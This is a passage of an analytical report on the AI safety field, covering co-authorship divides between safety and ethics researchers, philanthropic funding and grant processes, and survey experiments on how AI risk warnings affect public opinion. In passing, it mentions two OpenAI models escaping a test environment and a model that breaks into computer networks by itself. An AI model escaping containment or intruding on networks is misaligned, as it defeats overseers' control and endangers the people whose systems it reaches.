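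The 83.1% figure does not mean that researchers keep to one subject. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the proportion of its keywords that came from their safety list. Of the 4,564 authors, 27% had matched only safety keywords, 22% only ethics keywords, and 51% had a mixed record. A safety-only author could not have written a paper with an ethics-only author, because the joint paper would have given at least one of them a mixed record. Since the network has many links between the camps, the calculation presumably assigned mixed authors to the side they leaned towards. If so, many of the people behind the 83.1% have worked on both subjects.

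The keywords may exaggerate the mixing. The safety list includes "validation" and "testing", and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a fairness paper that mentions validation would look mixed. Still, half the active authors is a large share for two communities that supposedly don't talk to each other.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps is fragile, because it depends on a handful of people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. Then they kept the network as it was, shuffled the camp labels at random and measured again:

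| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between camps that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between camps that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs that a chain of up to five links connects | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows give little support to the argument. Even when the labels mean nothing, the top 5% of authors carry 86.4% of the chains, so a few hubs would hold the whole network together whatever the camps were. The third row is better evidence of separation, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected in five links, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to safety researchers than to others in ethics. At seven links, the difference between pairs within a camp and pairs across camps was no longer statistically significant.

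People in any specialism tend to write papers with others in it. The figures show that safety and ethics researchers form two groups, but the random networks can't show whether the split is unusually wide. That would require a comparison with other pairs of fields, such as computer vision and language processing.

### Problems that both camps study

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) proposes that the camps could cooperate on particular problems even if their values differ. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the camps now deal with each other. Some people try to discredit the other side, some refuse to discuss the disagreement, and some share conferences while pursuing separate agendas. Others practice what they call critical bridging, stating openly where the two sides disagree and looking for work they can do together anyway.

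To find problems that both fields work on, the researchers compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were everything two leading ethics conferences had published since 2018. The safety papers were the 383 from the earlier review and 1,397 more from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three types of risk, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. A paper that fitted a category from the other field's list pointed to a shared problem.

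| Shared problem | Emphasis in ethics papers | Emphasis in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations that affected people can understand and use | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Faulty benchmarks | Fairness and equal outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrolled abilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability over the system's life |
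| Opaque training data | Where the data came from, including copyrighted and abusive material | What the model memorises and what it can then do |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system is still fair | Whether it still works |

The table also shows why a shared problem may not lead to shared research. A safety team's explanation of a model's behaviour might be good enough for an engineer to fix it but useless to someone whose loan application the model rejected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods involving the people affected, which are common in ethics research, are almost absent from safety research. Ethics researchers did not study how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

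Toxic-language filters look like a more promising case. A single test could measure how much abuse a filter misses and how often it blocks harmless sentences in African American English. A developer would need both numbers before deciding how strict to make the filter. Roytburg and Miller recommend a similar benchmark, which a model passes only if it resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. People could adopt either proposal without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

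The mapping study also found that the two literatures are becoming more alike. It used a program that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the average similarity between the fields rose over the years. This was mostly because safety papers came to resemble the typical ethics paper, which could mean that safety researchers have taken up the concerns of ethics. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers now write with the help of language models, which make everybody's prose more alike.

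Silva and Oduro's sampling limits what their comparison can show. They classified papers as ethics based on the conference that published them, although they found 63 safety papers at the three ethics conferences they studied. More importantly, they identify opportunities to cooperate but don't test whether people who take them come to trust one another. They deliberately left out differences in philosophy and funding, which they concede may be the main causes of hostility. They also accept that open confrontation is sometimes useful, since a compromise can leave both sides with weaker rules than either wanted.

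### Four places where the safety community makes knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the habits and institutions of the AI safety community, and presented early results at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. This approach can help explain how people come to believe that a problem is worth a career, which counting papers can't show. They call the community an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. According to Silva and Oduro's summary of the work, the community grew up mainly outside universities and includes researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance.

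Ahmed and her colleagues describe a hypothetical computer science student interested in the ethics of AI. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI, and follows the advice there about how to do the most good with her career. She gets a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. One community has supplied her reading, her career plan and her idea of which problems matter, though nobody has deceived or pressured her.

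The researchers analysed four places where this happens, and each can affect priorities in its own way:

- **Forums and career advice** decide which subjects newcomers hear about first. A career adviser who ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, as 80,000 Hours does, influences where people spend years of work.
- **Forecasting** turns opinions about future AI into probabilities and dates, which other people then use to argue that a problem is urgent.
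- **Research papers** translate the community's moral concerns into technical problems that an engineer can work on.
- **Prize competitions** attract outsiders to questions that the organisers have chosen. The contest that Bates entered, for example, had set a probable range for the risk before anybody sent in an essay.

This account helps in judging priorities mainly by giving a reason to discount some kinds of agreement. If a forecaster, a prize judge and a researcher who wrote an agenda all took their view of the greatest danger from the same forum discussion, they provide little more evidence together than one of them would alone.

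However, describing how a belief spreads doesn't show that it is wrong, since people also learn sound medicine from teachers who know one another. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe the safety community in depth but not AI ethics, which has its own conferences, mentors and favourite texts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that nobody has produced an equivalent study of AI ethics, so there is no way yet to tell which of these habits are peculiar to safety and which are common to any young field.

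The work also appeared in a journal's special issue that was openly critical of the AI industry. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* carried an interview with Ahmed, another contributor and two people who introduced the collection. Other papers in the issue criticised the promise of utopia through human-level AI and the idea of rights for robots. The observations can be accurate despite this sceptical starting point, but sympathetic researchers might have picked out different practices.

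### The charge of insularity

Transformer covers the AI safety community closely, and its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism of the community. Universities produced the foundations of modern AI, including the first artificial neural networks and much of the theory of how they learn. Less than a decade ago, an academic could still afford to train a language model. Yet researchers who worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual community. The article argues that they escaped academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths.

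A forum post can appear on the day its author finishes it, and readers can object within hours, while a journal may take months to find two reviewers. Frontier models are out of date within a year, so a slow review can make a result useless. But forum readers have chosen to be there, and they may be slower to question a premise that nearly all of them accept than to find a mistake in a calculation. An academic reviewer from another discipline is more likely to question the premise, although reviewers have shared blind spots too.

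Publication records only partly support the charge that AI safety research is isolated. Silva and Oduro found that 97% of the safety papers they counted appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, where reviewers and audiences come from across those fields. This suggests that a large and growing part of safety research goes through ordinary academic review. However, it is isolated from the ethics conferences and the social scientists who publish there.

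The records also omit the work that the critics have most in mind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left the forums out of their review, though they acknowledged that forums are central to how parts of the community discuss safety. When they extended the collection for the mapping study, they again excluded blog posts, because posts usually lack the standard information about authors and subjects that the analysis needs. The largest studies of AI safety research have therefore measured its least insular part, and arguments that appear only on forums remain almost uncounted.

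Transformer published a reply from a reader who agreed with the article and added that researchers who write mainly for one another never learn to write for anyone else. The reader said they release technical papers in raw form and appeal to billions of future lives, with few stories about people and little explanation for non-experts. The reader thought climate scientists had at least made their research understandable, whatever happened afterwards. This is one person's impression, and it concerns how the research is communicated to the public more than its quality.

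## What the grant records show about money and warnings

Grant records show who paid for AI safety research, how much and when, which papers seldom do. The records therefore allow a rough test of whether public warnings bring money into the field.

### Who pays

Outside the AI companies, a few wealthy donors pay for much of the work, usually through foundations and advisers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares them in a digest last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a small funder itself, and it warns that its figures are often best guesses. Its largest entries are:

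| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No application route for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Its own research, followed by recommendations to rich donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Mostly its own research |
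| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100 million | Doesn't take unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Applications, judged by part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Applications, judged by part-time evaluators |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. SFF has published each grant it recommended. Longview gave $200 million as an aim in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November, and the $250 million figure is Manifund's estimate.

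Coefficient Giving's figures differ slightly from Manifund's. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026. These sums cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Those lists also omit some large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

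Adding up the table would not give an accurate total for the field. Some money appears twice because one funder pays another. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants, which Manifund lists separately. The entries also mix plans, promises and payments. For example, Coefficient's promise of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years.

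Announcements by grantees can mislead in a similar way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and calls them a "diverse funding base". But according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that copies grant records, Coefficient alone recommended $28.7 million for FAR.AI in September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant, as the dates suggest, the other four supporters contributed very little of it. SFF's share that year was $919,000, of which $719,000 depended on other people's donations.

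### One selection process, step by step

SFF began in 2019 as a way for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to give money away without either reading every application or handing the decision to a committee. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method, to which later rules have added some details:

1. An applicant asks for a speculation grant, a fast grant that one of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Getting one guarantees a place in the main round.
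2. Part-time recommenders skim the applications and choose which to study. In 2026 there were about 200, and each recommender had to form an opinion on at least 50.
3. For each of these, the recommender draws a curve that shows how much good each further dollar would do. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. The donor draws curves for the recommenders, which show how much he values letting each of them direct more money.
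5. Software turns all the curves into grant sizes, and the donor can make final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar does 10 units of good in group A and 6 in group B, and that the good done by the next dollar falls by 1 unit for every $100,000 a group receives. Applying the philanthropist's expected-value rule to each dollar in turn, the recommender does the most good with $600,000 by giving $500,000 to A and $100,000 to B, because another dollar would then do 5 units of good in either group.

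An applicant needs only one enthusiastic group of recommenders, whereas topics did well at the Singapore meetings if nobody objected to them. The three groups of recommenders in 2025 were the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. The Freedom recommenders directed $1,561,000 to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Main recommenders $46,000 and the Fairness recommenders nothing. The Freedom recommenders directed $7,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Fairness recommenders $318,000.

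The choice of recommenders and the donor's trust in them therefore matter a great deal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want safety and ethics researchers to cooperate, were two of the three Fairness recommenders. SFF had expected the Fairness and Freedom tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the Fairness group directed $1.8 million and the Freedom group $14 million. Tallinn may have given the Fairness group's advice less weight, or its members may have seen fewer good uses for the money, and the published totals are consistent with both explanations.

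In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from the 2026 round criticised the process. The organisers had asked for 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The recommender probably read no application in full, and says colleagues often relied on AI-written summaries. Applicants waited five months for a decision. Someone replying on behalf of SFF said that recommenders did divide up the proposals, and that speculation grants exist for people who can't wait. More than $8 million of these grants had gone out in April and May. The recommender still thought the final choices were moderately good, probably achieving over half of what a better system could with the same money.

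Coefficient is much faster because a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Fast decisions suit projects that can't wait, but they leave fewer chances for somebody to notice a mistake.

Governments tend to add more checks. The UK AI Security Institute first asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for a short expression of interest, according to the institute's *Grants*. It draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks, and one of its researchers then helps each shortlisted applicant with the full proposal. The institute then decides within four weeks. The research must fit its remit, and it normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones.

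### How a few donors shape the subject

Researchers have fewer independent places to apply than there are funders, because some funders share the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also paid $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in SFF's main round of 2026, and Tallinn paid the rest. Both men contribute to Lightcone Commons too. Coefficient is trying to broaden its donor base, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year. Its total giving across all causes was over $1 billion.

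A single funding call can change what a small field works on. By early November 2024, the public database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) listed $28 million in technical AI safety grants for that year. Evaluations and benchmarks accounted for 68% of that sum, mostly because of one call for proposals on testing language models. Excluding evaluations, technical grants had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

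The 68% figure is less dramatic next to everything the funder paid for. It comes from a hand count of an incomplete database, with most grants sorted by title alone. The evaluation grants it found total about $19 million, only 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient now reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Much of the rest went to training and other fieldbuilding, which the funder recorded elsewhere.

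Critics of this emphasis worried that evaluations would reveal dangerous AI systems without stopping anyone from building them. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that test results can persuade people to put more effort into safeguards. OpenAI's response to its tests of Astra supports this claim, because the company delayed work and moved engineers before release. However, the views of O'Brien's respondents are not fully independent evidence that evaluations deserve the money, because funding calls influence who specializes in evaluations.

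Staff time also shapes what gets funded. Coefficient calls it the main limit on its impact. Manifund estimates that 75 Coefficient staff work on AI, which comes to over $13 million in funding per person in 2026. The obvious solution is to give more money to groups the staff already know, and most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. In one of them, Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. BlueDot, by contrast, has made 1,181 rapid grants averaging about $3,000.

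Smaller donors often look for projects that the largest donor doesn't fund. The critic of SFF explains that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is often happy for other donors to skip the groups it funds fully and support good projects that it can't or won't fund. Donors who do this are giving to neglected projects, but the largest donor's choices still influence where others give.

### The letters of 2015 and 2023

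Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute within days of the 2015 open letter that the institute had organised, and the money paid for the kind of research the letter recommended. This looks like the clearest case of a letter that brought in money, but the letter was hardly a warning. Musk didn't need to be persuaded of the danger, since he had called AI an existential threat the year before, and he had probably been discussing a gift of that size before the letter appeared. The letter may well have helped him decide where to send the money.

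The order of events is more awkward for anyone who credits the letters of 2023 with the British government's £100 million:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter |
| 24 April | The government announces an initial £100 million for the taskforce |
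| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |

The extinction statement came too late to have produced the money. The pause letter could have influenced the amount, but the government had decided to create the taskforce before the letter was written. ChatGPT's success since November 2022 better explains both the decision and the amount, and the April announcement was as much about building and adopting AI in Britain as about safety. The warnings are more likely to have changed what the money was for. By November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models.

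Tallinn's giving also rose in 2023. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its rounds distributed about $18 million in 2022 and $42 million in 2023. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million organised by another programme, Lightspeed Grants, and without that money the increase is about 80%. But SFF's rounds had already grown from $5.4 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021, without any comparable public warning. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so he was almost certainly concerned about AI risk before it published its pause letter.

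Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, argues that most practical progress came from dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years, rather than from "splashy public communications". His employer funds such people, so he has an interest in crediting them. He concedes that many of them had read arguments about AI risk years earlier. If he is right, a warning might affect funding mainly by persuading a future donor or grantmaker, and the effect might come too late to detect by comparing the dates of warnings and grants.

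### The growth of 2026

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. A month earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). The timing doesn't show that the letter led to the increase. Coefficient had already more than doubled its AI safety spending in 2025 and had spent the spring of 2026 speeding up its approvals. The letter also followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment, which could have alarmed donors on its own.

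Coefficient's stated reasons don't include a public warning. It points to experts who now expect transformative AI sooner. The head of its AI grantmaking cites progress in AI's abilities, coding agents, revenue growth at AI companies and personal daily use of the technology. Coefficient also expects new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use those donors' money well.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a similar reason for five smaller grants worth just over $1 million. It says the risks of frontier AI "are no longer hypothetical", because Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks by itself. Funders may prefer to cite evidence than admit that a campaign influenced them. Still, both reasons describe what AI systems can do, which is the kind of evidence that engineering-focused practice produces.

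New wealth is another possible cause. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and its value has since risen many times over. If donors have more to give, their other causes should also receive more, and this has happened. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced $1 billion from Coefficient for global health, up from the $175 million planned for the year. Coefficient's spending on biosecurity more than doubled, and it is increasing its grants for farm animals. A warning about AI doesn't easily explain a larger budget for malaria. Shorter forecasts might, because a donor who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has a reason to spend sooner on everything.

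The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. Anyone who funds AI policy while owning part of an AI company has a conflict of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation and keep no stake.

SFF's record growth in 2026 also came from a donor who had already funded AI safety for years. Its main round recommended $63.13 million, nearly twice the 2025 total. Tallinn paid $34.10 million of that, compared with $34.33 million the year before. All of the increase came from Moskovitz, who joined as the round's second donor.

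A better place to look for the effect of warnings is among newer donors. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning, widely shared online, that AI could kill everyone. Over the next five weeks or so, three sizeable commitments followed:

- On 14 September the German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million over three to seven years.
- On 15 September Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, promised $5 million for safety research.
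- On 13 October Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Coxon's warning may have hastened these three commitments, but the dates alone are weak evidence that it did. Beckers had been funding AI safety through his own foundation since 2023, large commitments take time to prepare, and all three followed a summer of serious incidents.

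Grants can also pay for warnings. One of the Founders Pledge grants was $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and a newsroom. In 2025 SFF recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Future of Life Institute pays people who make online content about AI safety, and since September 2026 it has prioritized subjects including loss of control. So if warnings and grants rise together, the grants may have caused some of the warnings.

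### How funders talk about the work

The British government promotes alignment research to the public as a way to increase AI use. In February 2026, OpenAI added £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute, and Microsoft and others also contributed. The fund then had over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who calls trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and says that alignment research tackles it. In the release, the government promises faster medical scans and new jobs, and only briefly mentions that powerful models might become difficult to control.

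The fund's own site gives researchers a darker account. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also begins with medical breakthroughs and clean energy, but warns of future systems that people cannot fully understand or control, with "profound implications for global safety and security". Both descriptions can be true of the same research, but they suggest different measures of success. Research that uncovers a serious fault in a popular model would make AI safer and could make the public trust it less, at least for a while. The government offers no evidence that alignment research raises public trust.

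The reassuring frame didn't bring in more money either. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. The fund's site now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

SFF is more worried about messages that go too far. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs it, says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also won't recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The policy may be partly a response to the attacks on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, which started a fierce argument about the language of AI safety, as Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reported.

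This limits applicants' tone, not how alarming their conclusions can be. Tallinn himself wants speed limits on AI development, off-switches and committees with a veto. But "inflame" is vague, and a cautious applicant may avoid saying things that SFF would have accepted. The critic of the 2026 round says that confusing new eligibility rules, some meant to limit the share of "advocacy" projects, wasted evaluators' time. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the process had caused confusion and delays. He said that some applications favoured by evaluators had not gone forward.

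For disputed cases, the company asked nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) page *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* says that their opinions are not binding, and that groups working in the same area as a proposed grant are especially useful. These groups know the subject, but they may also compete with the applicant for money and attention. At least three of the four panel members named so far received recommendations from SFF in 2025. One is the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

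SFF went further on 3 October 2026, when it withdrew a recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, saying it had learned of public statements by him that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He kept a speculation grant that SFF had already paid, but the donors would not pay the rest. The case shows that researchers can lose a grant over public remarks even after a favourable technical judgment. It is not evidence that SFF punishes people for saying AI is dangerous, because the announcement, as Manifund quotes it, doesn't describe the statements. Other grantees have good reason to take notice because there are so few large donors.

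### Whether warnings helped to pay for the technology

Some critics think that warnings have drawn more money into building advanced AI than into making it safe. Investors who hear that a machine could end humanity also hear that it might be extraordinarily powerful. The early history offers some support for this view. In December 2015, eleven months after his gift for safety research, Musk helped to found OpenAI, whose backers pledged $1 billion, 100 times the amount of his gift. The founders presented OpenAI as a way to ensure that advanced AI would benefit everyone, so concern about the danger was part of the case for building the technology.

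Altman later drew the same connection. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when few people took human-level AI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to enjoy crediting a fierce critic of his company, but he was also in a position to know. Similarly, people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021 with money from donors who already worried about AI risk.

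The argument is much weaker for later investment. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, after ChatGPT had attracted millions of users but before the pause letter and the extinction statement. By 2026 investors no longer needed warnings to convince them that AI might be powerful, because they could look at AI companies' revenue growth, which Coefficient calls unprecedented. Warnings probably affected investment most when the field was small, because a few convinced people could then start a company that would not otherwise have existed.

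Safety institutions can also end up supporting investment directly. Transformer reported that Britain's AI minister said in April 2026 that the AI Security Institute would help direct a $675 million fund for the country's AI industry. The institute grew out of the 2023 taskforce, whose money was meant from the start for building AI as well as making it safe.

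## Experiments on warnings

Researchers can isolate the effect of a warning with a survey experiment, in which they show the warning to some people and not to others. They can't do this with grant records alone, because other events at the same time may also have affected funding.

### How a survey experiment isolates a message

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and let a computer put each of them at random into one of two groups. One group reads an article about AI and extinction. The other, the control group, reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same question about regulation. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and previous interest in AI, and any news that breaks that day reaches both. Apart from luck, only the article can explain a difference in their answers:

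effect of the message = average answer with the message − average answer without it

If 62% of people who read a warning support regulation and 57% of the control group do, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 9 points.

Researchers who question the same people before and after a message, with no control group, can't rule out other explanations for a change in answers. People may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or the first round of questions may have made them think about the subject. If there is a control group but its members read nothing, the difference between the groups includes the effect of reading anything about AI. Giving them a neutral article about AI of the same length would remove that effect.

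### What fear-appeal theory predicts

Most research on frightening messages, or fear appeals, comes from health campaigns. Studies of these appeals had produced inconsistent results, and the communication scholar Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model to drivers who text. In this model, a driver who reads a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad a crash would be and how likely it is. If the threat seems serious, the driver then judges efficacy, meaning whether putting the phone away would prevent a crash and whether they could do it. Drivers who answer yes change their behaviour, while those who answer no try to reduce their fear instead, perhaps by deciding that they can text safely.

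Members of the public cannot make frontier AI systems safer on their own, so efficacy depends mostly on whether a law would work and whether a vote or a letter would help pass it. If the model is right, a warning that offers no remedy, such as the 2023 extinction statement, should raise perceived risk but do less to prompt action. The pause letter named a remedy, so it should have prompted more action, at least among readers who thought a pause was possible.

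Health researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents say they provoke defensive reactions and help only in very rare cases, while proponents say they change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* adds that the relationship between fear and persuasion is linear in some studies and curved in others, so more fear may not always persuade more.

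A review of 54 articles on vaccination, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but had more effect on attitudes. Only one study measured what people did. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

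### A frightening article and a hopeful one

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested similar ideas on AI in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. The student randomly divided them into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article highlighted promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

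| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk from AI? | The fear article raised the answers most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines? | All three articles raised support, the hope article by the most, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant |
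| Should there be a six-month pause on some AI development? | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Will you read more about the risks, or talk about them, in the next six months? | The fear and hope articles both raised intentions, by small amounts |

In the control group, 2% of people rated the risk extremely high, the top answer on a 7-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. Each group had about 300 people, so that is roughly 6 people compared with 27. The article clearly had an effect, but more than 90% of its readers chose a lower rating.

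The difference in support for regulation between the two articles could easily be due to chance, so the summary beneath the student's forum post is too strong when it says that the hopeful appeal created greater support. In the student's analysis of what influenced support, people who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, but readers found the fear article less credible. The hope article caused less fear but made up for it by persuading readers that regulation would work, as Witte's model predicts.

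The evidence for these reasons is weaker than the evidence for the effects. The student randomised which article people read but not how they felt, and someone who already favoured regulation may have been readier to believe that it works. Each appeal had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could also explain the results. The student calls the work "highly imperfect" and says it tested too many things without robust hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme, helped pay for it.

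The pause result suggests that the best tone depends on the policy a campaigner wants. Readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause, presumably because people who think others have the problem under control see less need to stop. Campaigners for a moratorium therefore have more reason to stress danger, while those who want a new regulator should explain how it would reduce the danger.

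### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and others have expressed similar views. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

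If the claim holds for the public, people who read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

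One group of participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. A second group saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

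The table compares people who saw the existential headlines with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
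|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
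| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised concern about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but on a ten-point version of the same question, the rise of 0.31 was not significant after adjustment. In most comparisons, concern about immediate harm rose slightly or stayed the same. The control group read nothing, so some of these small increases may come from reading about any danger from AI.

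Only the second experiment's fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harm supports the distraction claim. Participants may have found bias less serious after reading about the end of humanity. But they also rated immediate harm as somewhat more likely, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its confidence interval was roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop that large. Participants in all groups of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

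These results are good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms. Ratings can't show whether the stories take up scarce attention, because a participant can give every harm a high rating, while a parliamentary committee with ten hearings or an editor with one front page has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, but they tested the distraction claim using the separate ratings. They did not study officials, whose attention the House of Lords was worried about.

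### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. Each respondent therefore saw a typical message three or four times.

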